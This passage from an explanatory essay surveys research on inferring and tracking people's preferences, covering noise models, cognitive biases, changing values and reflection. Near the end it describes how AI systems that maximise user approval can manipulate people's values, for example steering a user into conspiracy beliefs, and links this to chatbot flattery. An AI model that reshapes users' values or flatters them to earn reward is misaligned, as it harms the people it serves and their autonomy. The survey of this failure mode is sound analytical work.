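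Liang and colleagues proved that an assistant in this position makes errors in proportion to time if it never uses feedback after acting. In their proof, the assistant chooses between two actions, and the user's preference switches once, with equal probability at any of *T* rounds. The assistant sees nothing that reveals when the switch happens. At round *t*, the old action is wrong with probability *t*/*T*, and the new action is wrong with probability (*T* − *t*)/*T*. The assistant's best strategy is to keep the old action for the first half of the rounds and then change to the new one, which still produces about *T*/4 errors on average, or 25 in 100 rounds and 250 in 1,000. An assistant that learns from its first error after each switch makes at most one error per switch, however long it runs.

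The result depends on the assistant asking only when it is unsure. If it checked every ten rounds whether Omar still liked Coke, it would make about five errors per switch without any feedback after acting. So the assistant needs some regular source of new information, such as corrections.

Liang and colleagues tested four versions of the assistant on simulated users, whose preferences the team changed partway through. Language models played the users, with a fixed rule judging purchases in the shopping tasks. These are the success rates in later tests without feedback:

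| Version | Household tasks, before the change | Household tasks, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the version that only asked questions ended up doing worse than a version with no memory, because it kept acting on outdated notes. In the shopping tasks, it improved after the change but still did worse than the versions that learned from corrections. The household users had systematically reversed their preferences, for example from herbal tea to energy drinks when drowsy. Real people seldom change so completely, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm from old notes.

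The proof also assumes that every correction is right, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant cannot handle mistaken ones. Suppose Omar objects by mistake to 5% of correct actions, and the assistant rewrites its notes each time. Each rewrite will make it get the next round wrong, so it will make about 5 errors in every 100 rounds even if his preferences never change, and its errors will again grow in proportion to time. Waiting for a second correction before rewriting the notes would prevent most of these errors, but the assistant would make one extra mistake whenever his preferences really change.

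## What goes wrong when the model of human noise is wrong?

All these methods, whether they treat values as fixed or changing, depend on an assumption about how noisy people's answers are. If that assumption is wrong, a system can infer the wrong preferences, and more answers may only increase its confidence in them. The simplest case is a wrong value of β, the consistency parameter.

### Assuming too much consistency

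Suppose Nadia answers ten questions about how a robot should behave in her home, and the robot compares two hypotheses. One of them is true: she cares about tidiness, so the tidier option is worth 1 more to her in nine of the questions and 4 more in the tenth. The other is that she doesn't care, so the options are always equal. She picks the tidier option nine times but slips on the tenth question. A β of about 0.5 would fit these answers best. The table shows what the robot concludes if its β is right, five times too low or five times too high:

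| Assumed β | What her ten answers imply |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | She cares about tidiness, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | She cares about tidiness, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 2.5 | She doesn't care, by 44 to 1 |

With β set to 2.5, the model predicts that a person who valued tidiness that much would make Nadia's slip only once in about 22,000 tries, so one slip outweighs nine correct answers. At 0.1, the robot learns slowly, but no single answer can mislead it much.

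*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that setting the rationality parameter β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Simulated people moved through grids of coloured squares, where the colours determined the reward. They gave five demonstrations, comparisons or stop signals, from which a system inferred the reward. When the people were very noisy, a system that assumed a β of 1 did much worse than one that had estimated β beforehand from feedback on goals it already knew.

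Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If she never makes mistakes, a system with a low β would still learn the right ranking of options. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that her true goal would then fit her choices best whatever the β, but a goal with the same ranking and larger gaps between options would fit even better.

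A wrong β can be harmless. Choices determine only the product of β and the gap in utility, so a system that is free to rescale its utilities can compensate for a β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere. It can't compensate if the size of the rewards is limited, or if some kinds of feedback are noisier than others. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A system that used 1 for both would rely too much on the demonstrations and too little on the comparisons.

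β also affects which question a system should ask next. A very noisy person who can demonstrate any route will often pick one that reveals little about her goal. A comparison limits her to two routes, which the system can choose to be informative. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, and less informative when it was high. This qualifies Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are more useful at first.

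Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, using slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the system chose its own questions. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be. The method also requires people to pursue an assigned goal, and their consistency may differ when they pursue their own goals.

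### Mistakes that follow a pattern

No value of β is right for a person whose mistakes all go in the same direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan studied such mistakes in *Human irrationality* (2021) using simulated people. A rational planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time. For example, some simulated people were short-sighted and ignored distant rewards, while others were optimists who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

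In one example, a person moves around a small icy grid with two rewards, one near and one far. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the far reward and walks to the near one even if it is worth much less. A system that models her as rational but noisy will conclude that the far reward can't be much better.

Suppose the system begins with three equally likely hypotheses: the far reward is better by 3, the rewards are equal, or the near reward is better by 3. The first is true. If β is 1, one walk to the near reward cuts the probability of the true hypothesis from 33% to 3%, and a second walk cuts it to 0.2%. If the person's choices were only noisy, later walks would correct the error, but a short-sighted person goes to the near reward every time.

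Chan and colleagues found that modelling biased people as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour. However, their measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, and they set β to 10, which makes such mistakes more likely. Ghosal and colleagues simulated some of the same biases and found that estimating β helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with optimists. Even where it helped, the system often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias, so a lower β can limit the damage but doesn't identify what the person wants.

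If a system has an accurate model of a person's bias, biased behaviour can tell it more about their goals than rational behaviour would. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave drivers one of four sets of goals. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their goals, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those goals. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. When a system was given this shorter planning distance, it typically raised the probability it assigned to the correct goals from 25% to about 50%.

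In many of the simulations, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. But these results come entirely from simulations, because researchers don't know real people's true goals and so can't check what a system infers about them.

### Habits

Some apparent mistakes are habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person with three routes to work who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. If the usual model is given her preferences about routes, it confidently predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats her four choices of A as unrelated errors.

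Laidlaw and Dragan apply the logistic rule to a person's whole way of behaving, which they call a policy. A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but tends to stick to whichever she has. Suppose the system starts with a 10% chance that Nadia habitually takes A and a 90% chance that she habitually takes B, and assumes that she follows her habit 95% of the time. After she takes A once, the chance that A is her habit rises to 68%. After she takes A four times, the system is almost certain that A is her habit.

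They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the usual model predicted players' moves no better than chance. The new model adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes, and did nearly as well as one trained on a large amount of human play. AI partners trained with the new model also played better with a simulated human than those trained with the usual model. Letting the partners use the player's earlier moves made little difference, though, so adapting to individuals may not explain that advantage.

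These tests gave the system the players' goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to help with learning unknown goals too, but leave this to future work. The model would probably make the system less overconfident there. Suppose a person who prefers route A is nine times as likely to take it as a person who prefers route B. Four walks along A favour a preference for A by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, if each was a separate choice, but by only about 9 to 1 if they all reflect a single choice of habit. But if the habit comes from a bias, the system will still tend to infer the wrong preference.

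### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Even a system that could predict a person perfectly might not know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from how well she pursues them. They describe a person as a goal combined with a planner, which turns the goal into actions. Suppose Nadia always takes the stairs. All of these combinations explain that equally well:

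| Her goal | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Take the stairs | Do whatever serves the goal best |
| Avoid the stairs | Do whatever serves the goal worst |
| None | Take the stairs out of fixed habit |

Observing Nadia more wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the system can already predict what she would do in every situation. Uncertainty about the scale of her utilities is harmless, since doubling them all leaves their order unchanged, but a system that inferred the opposite of Nadia's goal would work against her.

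When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of Nadia's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that just generates her actions. The three explanations in the table are almost that short because each adds only a simple rule.

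A more sensible explanation might be that Nadia wants to stay healthy but overestimates some risks and forgets things. This explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing both the goal and the planner would add little more than two minus signs, and the reversed version would be about as simple and predict the same behaviour.

Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" one. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single symbol, but only if they already knew which explanation was right.

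Nobody is likely to build a system that assumes people want the opposite of what they choose, but less extreme cases are harder. Suppose Omar smokes every day and sometimes tries to stop. He may want to quit but be addicted, or he may enjoy smoking and try to quit only when other people make him feel guilty. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem to a choice between scientific theories. We can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but the choice between two accounts of Omar's goals matters even when their predictions are the same, because only one would lead a system to help him quit.

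Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions about people's goals or planning that it can't learn from observation. They add that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, a system has unlimited data about a person's behaviour and unlimited computing power. Such a system could predict every chess move Omar would make, including his blunders, but if it copied him, it would play no better than he does. To play better on his behalf, it would have to know which moves were blunders, and a record of his moves doesn't show that. The problem is harder outside chess, because most of what people want isn't defined by rules the way winning is.

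### Building in assumptions about mistakes

One response is to give the system a list of common human mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) takes this approach. Its method infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes soonest.

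Suppose Nadia usually walks home the long way to avoid a bakery, but buys a cake whenever roadworks force her past it. Neither a simple liking for cake nor a simple dislike of it explains both choices, but hyperbolic discounting can. Suppose the cake's value to her is 5 and the later harm to her health is 8, and she divides each by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the number of hours until it happens. At the bakery, the cake is worth 5 and the harm, an hour away, feels like 8/2 = 4, so she buys it. Three hours earlier, the cake feels like 5/4 = 1.25 and the harm like 8/5 = 1.6, so she plans to avoid it.

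A system that accounts for this bias can infer the harm to Nadia's health from a pattern that would otherwise look like noise. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers supplied the assumption about how people err. If Nadia takes the detour because she likes the park, the system may infer her preferences incorrectly.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them, but they still needed assumptions. One version assumed that people were close to noisily rational, and another learned how people plan from examples where their goals were known. Chan and colleagues report that learning the biases had very limited benefit over assuming noisy rationality. Shah's team attributed this to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning.

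### What response times add

A different approach is to record more than the choice itself. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) also uses the time a person takes to choose. Its method relies on the diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds.

Suppose the bounds are at +½ for A and −½ for B, and the evidence moves towards A at an average rate equal to the gap in utility. On average, the total at the end equals this rate multiplied by the time taken. Scoring a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average final total is also half the average score. Setting these equal gives

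gap = ½ × average score/average time.

Response times help most when a person almost always makes the same choice. If Nadia values job A 5 points above job B and 10 points above job C, she will almost certainly pick A every time in ten comparisons with each. Her choices won't show which gap is larger, but she will take about half as long to choose between A and C.

Sun and colleagues trained models to predict a person's choices from a few of that person's earlier answers, without retraining for each person. In simulations with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 93% to 91% for people similar to those in the data. In data from 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63% to 71% when the model had 16 earlier answers from each person, but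 by only about 2 percentage points when it had four.

The team also claims that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network. Under the logistic rule they assume, enough varied choices would reveal the size of every gap, so the obstacle is how that network uses the choices.

Response times have their own noise, since a person may read slowly or answer the phone. A more cautious person also has wider bounds, so she responds more slowly than a less cautious person with the same preferences. The formula attributes this difference to her utilities, which makes comparisons between people unreliable. Response times don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. Someone who reliably chose what she wanted least could be just as quick, because speed shows how strongly she prefers one option to the other but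 not which one she prefers.

### Correcting for flipped labels

In training data for chatbots, engineers can treat errors more simply, as labels that someone has flipped by accident. Suppose each label has the same known chance ε of being wrong. Training normally minimises a loss, ℓ, which measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label. The corrected version is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(label) − εℓ(opposite label)]/(1 − 2ε).

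Suppose ε is 0.2, and the model's prediction has a loss of 0.2 on the true label and 1.6 on the opposite one. The average loss in ordinary training would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.48, so the flipped labels make a good prediction look worse than it is. The corrected loss is about −0.27 when the label is right and 2.07 when it is wrong. These average to 0.8 × (−0.27) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.2, the loss on the true label.

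This works for any prediction. When we average over right and wrong labels, the opposite label's loss cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The true label's loss is multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves exactly that loss.

But the correction makes training less stable, because it divides the gap between the losses for right and wrong labels by 1 − 2ε. In the example, the gap grows from 1.4 to 2.3, and if ε were 0.45 it would be 14. If each pair of responses has only one label, a flexible model can also keep lowering its corrected loss by becoming more and more confident in that label, even if the label is wrong. Overestimating ε also makes the model overconfident, whereas assuming too much noise was the safer mistake when choosing β.

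A bigger problem is that people make more errors on hard pairs than on easy ones, so an average ε corrects the easy pairs too much and the hard ones too little.

The correction can make a systematic bias worse. Suppose 70% of raters choose a long, confident answer over a short, correct one. With ε set at 0.2, the corrected loss puts the true share at (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%. This happens because the correction relies on most labels being right.

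Majority voting also fails to correct errors that all raters share. If five raters each make independent errors 20% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 6% of pairs. If a common misunderstanding or stressful working conditions lead them to make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Shared errors are also harder to detect, because they don't produce disagreement. Two raters with independent 20% error rates would disagree on 32% of pairs, but two who always made the same errors would never disagree. An engineer who estimated ε from their disagreement would conclude that it was zero.

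### Giving some answers more weight

Newer methods allow reliability to vary. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most likely true preference, and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which annotators agree. The paper reports that the method outperforms widely used alternatives on standard chatbot tests.

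Weighting votes by each rater's accuracy can make a large difference. If raters err independently, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of that rater's odds of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, while one who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The 90% rater would outweigh five 60% raters who all disagreed with her.

But raters who seem unreliable may instead disagree with the majority. Suppose 70 raters always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer detailed ones. A method that judged raters by how often they agreed with the majority would treat the 30 as unreliable, although they never contradict themselves. Repeating questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would show that they are consistent. Giving more weight to pairs on which people agree has a similar drawback, because those pairs provide the least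 information about how people's values differ.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β for each comparison instead. A language model estimates the probability *D* that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*))).

Here θ is the level of suspected bias at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. The method measures suspected bias in the chosen answer rather than in the question, so a person who avoids a common bias keeps her full influence.

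To test this, Horter and colleagues used questions designed to provoke biases. A well-known one describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The team simulated annotators by labelling the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one.

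On 2,900 test questions from the larger dataset, a model answered 42.4% correctly before training, 67.6% after training with varying β, and about 2% after training with a fixed β. Fixed values from 0.1 to 1 all did badly, as did random ones. This is unsurprising because three-quarters of the labels were wrong, and changing β equally for all of them leaves the wrong labels in the majority. To outweigh the biased labels, the correct ones need a β more than three times as large. With five biased labels for every correct one, it must be more than five times as large, and accuracy fell to 53.5%.

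The method depends on the judging model recognising the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, training with varying β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the model's judgements where they were consistently wrong, so the method needs some correct labels in advance.

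After this adjustment, the judging model identified the biased answer in 82% of pairs, better than the trained model's 67.6%, though the two tasks differ. Training a model only on the judging model's verdicts would help show how much the human labels contribute. The simulated labels also came from questions with correct answers. When people disagree about who should receive a kidney, no answer key can show which of them is biased, and lowering β for some of their choices would mean following the judging model's values instead of theirs.

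## Which of a person's changing values should a system follow?

Even a system that could perfectly separate noise, mood and lasting change would have to decide which of a person's values to act on. Averaging her answers is itself one way of making that decision.

Suppose Nadia rates the importance of income at about 70 in nine quick surveys, then answers 40 after a weekend spent thinking about her budget and the next ten years. The average of all ten answers is about 67, which is a sensible estimate if every answer measures the same thing and the differences are errors. However, 40 may be the only answer she would defend. A statistician could justify giving it more weight if careful answers were less noisy, but her quick answers barely vary. Preferring the 40 therefore means deciding that what she thinks after reflection matters more than what she usually says, and data about her answers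 can't settle whether it does.

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, tested what people do when they can reconsider. In the main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again. In the first round, they gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs. Each person's inconsistency score, from 0 to 25, was the sum of the gaps between their paired answers. The score fell by 23% on average when people saw the cases separately again, and by 38% when they saw each pair together. In a third group, people also saw their own first answers and had to say whether these were consistent. Their scores fell by 48%, but the difference from 38% was not statistically significant.

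Noise alone wouldn't lower the average score, because new errors would replace the old ones. Still, 30% of the inconsistent pairs stayed unchanged, and some people kept inconsistencies they had acknowledged. Others may have matched their answers just to look consistent.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. If Omar rates an act 2 in one case and 5 in an equivalent one, he can become consistent by changing either rating. Averaging them would give 3.5, which he may well reject. Showing him both cases at least lets him choose the rating himself.

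### Present values or earlier ones

The simplest rule is to follow what the person wants now. She is the one making the decision, and overriding her takes away control of her own life. The rule is harder to defend when her values will have changed by the time she lives with the result. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety.

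Erik may already want his older self to be happy, in which case his present values count against the trip. Fernando's case is harder because his present and future values conflict. He can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity, which he now thinks is right, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

Following earlier values makes most sense when a person has deliberately restricted her later choices, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food. It makes less sense when she simply used to want something else. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in that and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. It would be strange to make her join the band because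 she wanted to be a musician for longer than she has wanted to study physics.

### A weighted sum over a life

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self gives every outcome a utility, and the person maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of these utilities, using her current beliefs about how likely each outcome is. The method doesn't have to ignore any self, and it draws on established work on combining different people's judgments.

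Aneri, another of his examples, must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. Conservation suits her current values. Police work would frustrate her now, but the job would probably change her values until it suited her slightly better than conservation does today. Suppose conservation is worth 8 to her, now and later, while police work is worth 4 by her current values and 8.2 by the values she would acquire. If her current and future values get equal weight, police work scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8.2 = 6.1, so she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher only if her future values get more than about 95% of the weight.

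This calculation assumes that an 8 means the same to both selves, which is as hard to establish as whether Omar wants something more than Nadia does. Pettigrew doesn't think that rationality requires any particular weights, but he suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example because they share more of her memories and values. He would also give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from.

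Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory does not settle how much weight each self should get. Giving extra weight to closer selves supports Fernando's decision to sign. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits and will prefer charity when she retires. The same weighting supports committing her money to portraits. Pettigrew's theory also allows extra weight for morally better values, so someone who thinks she should give to charity can get that result instead. A system that used his formula would therefore need someone to supply the weights, which would often determine the answer.

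### What the person would want after reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes following what people would want if they understood more. Yudkowsky wrote it as a goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity, but he introduces the idea with one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. The full proposal also includes what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

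Yudkowsky names three quantities that limit how far anyone can take this:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolated wish is unpredictable | Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The wish contradicts itself | If Fred gets a banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't he will complain |
| Distance | The wish is hard to explain to the person as he is now | Fred would need years of education to see why he would want it |

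Repeated questions can help measure spread, but they won't resolve a muddle, because Fred will be dissatisfied whatever he gets. When spread and muddle are too large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He also thinks distant wishes should have more power to prevent things than to cause them. If Fred's far-off future self would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons Fred can't now understand, that is a good reason to avoid destroying cheesecakes, but not a good reason to fill his life with them.

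The diamond is an easy case because learning where it is doesn't change what Fred wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. Enough learning could turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, whose wishes might mean nothing to the hunter-gatherer now. Nobody can check such a prediction by asking him. Yudkowsky warns against this kind of extrapolation between friends. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that, because people are too unreliable at predicting each other's volition and too eager to interfere. He adds that different precautions apply to AI, but a system that learns from a few noisy choices could easily have the same faults.

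### Margo's directive

These rules lead to different decisions in a much-discussed medical case. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* describes a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, known as Margo, who seemed very happy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she might have after developing Alzheimer's.

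In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) had already argued that such directives should prevail. He holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. A directive about dementia is a decision about the shape of a whole life, so on this view it deserves respect even if the person wouldn't make it now. Another explanation for letting people make their own decisions is that they usually know best what is good for them. That would give an old directive little force, because the person was guessing about a condition she had never experienced. But Dworkin points out that it doesn't explain why we let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't.

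Choosing which values to follow requires an account of when a later wish cancels an earlier one. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if he is certain to be appalled the next day. If he begs while temporarily deranged by an accident, Dworkin would refuse. The man wants the blood and will regret receiving it in both cases, but he can cancel his earlier refusal only while he is competent. Margo's severe dementia has removed that ability, so Dworkin would follow her directive.

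Dworkin later added that following the directive is also in Margo's interests. *Eudaimonia and well-being* explains his distinction between experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a meal, and critical interests, which concern the plans that give a life its shape. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, he held that critical interests matter more and survive when the person has forgotten them.

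Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, disagreed. She argued that treatment should be judged by the patient's present interests, so doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dignity and privacy matter greatly to most competent people but may make no difference to the well-being of someone with severe dementia. Following the directive could therefore seriously harm Margo to serve concerns she no longer has.

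This disagreement is partly about facts. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests or act autonomously. If some patients still can, their present wishes may have the authority that Dworkin reserves for competent people. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* cites the opposing argument that dementia destroys a person's values without replacing them, which would leave no new values to compete with the old ones. Dworkin also assumes that Margo is still the same person who signed, and he concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if she weren't.

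Pettigrew's method doesn't settle the case, because his suggested weights depend on when someone does the calculation. Suppose the Margo who signed rates treatment at −60, Margo today would rate it at +40, and the self at the time of the calculation gets 80% of the weight. On the day she signs, treatment scores 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 40 = −40. Today it scores 0.2 × (−60) + 0.8 × 40 = +20. Yudkowsky's method has trouble too. If Margo had learned before signing how happy she would be, she might have changed her mind, or she might have said that she didn't want that kind of happiness. Nobody can check now, because she can no longer follow the argument.

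Most users of AI systems are competent, so Dworkin's reasoning favours following their latest decision. Alice's later request for fast food would cancel her earlier instruction, even if she might greatly regret it, just as the competent Witness's plea cancels his document.

### Which changes should count?

Competence is a low bar, and competent people also change their answers for bad reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways in which preferences change, including learning, reflection, deliberate effort and adaptation to circumstances. Together with passing states and outside pressure, these give a system different reasons to follow a new answer:

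| Cause of the change | Reason to follow the new answer | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a fact | She would have wanted this before, had she known | Someone may have chosen which facts she saw |
| Reflection | She has checked her view against her other views | She may have talked herself into it |
| Deliberate effort | She wanted to change | The change may go further than she intended |
| Adapting to circumstances | She has to live in those circumstances | She may have given up on something she was denied |
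| Fatigue or mood | Little, except for choices about that moment | It can look like reflection |
| Pressure or manipulation | Little, though she may sincerely hold the new view | She may not know that it happened |

Learning is the easiest case, since a system can aim for what the person would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach could extend to reflection, but doubt that it can handle a deeper change of values, where the new values are no better informed than the old ones. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone often don't distinguish fatigue from reflection, which makes fatigue hard to exclude.

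A system could let the person decide by asking her afterwards whether she approves of the change. Pettigrew discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein to using this test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge changes a person's values, she may approve of it only because it worked, and successful manipulation would pass the test for the same reason.

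Asking the person beforehand avoids that problem. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness but would like to value it a little less. He could agree in advance to the change and spend more time with a light-hearted friend, knowing that he will pick up her attitude. But requiring agreement in advance would rule out many good changes. Charlie, the user of the therapy chatbot, might never have agreed to question thoughts that he endorsed at the time. If neither Charlie's earlier self nor his later self can decide which influences are acceptable, someone else has to, and in practice that will often be the company that built the chatbot.

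### When the system changes the person

So far, the person's values have mostly changed for reasons unrelated to the system, and the tracking methods described earlier assume this too. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in a framework called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function that scores the results. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another.

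In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob scores being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to normal. Suppose ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 0, and the system has ten turns. The best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores each turn | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
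|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's final approval will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even with a single turn, because the scoring never uses his original values, under which he objects to the change. Scoring each moment by the values Bob holds at the time leads to the same result once there are at least three turns. Changing Bob earns the system the most reward, so it will do this even without any intent to harm him.

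Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time rely on the user's judgment at each moment. Chatbot training often uses people's judgments of a response after they have read it. This resembles final approval and may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Following Bob's original values works here only because he starts out normal. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way, and would turn him back into one if he ever recovered. Following original values can also make a person miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores every further moment at −10.

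The paper compares eight objectives in all:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Approval at the end | Ignores everyone the person used to be |
| Initial reward | Approval by the original values | Can lock those values in |
| Natural shifts | Approval by the values she would have had without the system | Can't improve on how she would have changed anyway |
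| Constrained real-time | Approval at each moment, without altering how her values would have changed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Approval of the next step only | Less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged | Approval by one chosen set of values | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Improvements that every possible version of her accepts | Often permits only inaction |

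Systems that plan only for the short term can still do harm, because some ways of influencing people work immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that planned further ahead would avoid it. But planning further ahead also makes slow manipulation possible and rewarding, so no planning horizon is safe in every case.

The team proposes ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would do at least as well under it as if the system did nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. For Bob, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. The rule also requires knowing what would have happened without the system, which is hard to establish for someone who uses it every day.

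The numbers don't show which influence is wrong, either. Suppose Bob is a heavy drinker who scores help with quitting at −100. Once sober, he scores it at +100, and he relapses when the help stops. The mathematics is identical, but many people would now want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their examples and conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make moral judgments about which influences are acceptable. Their analysis assumes that the system already knows all of a person's possible preferences, so designers would still face this choice even with better measurement.

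### Standards for a role

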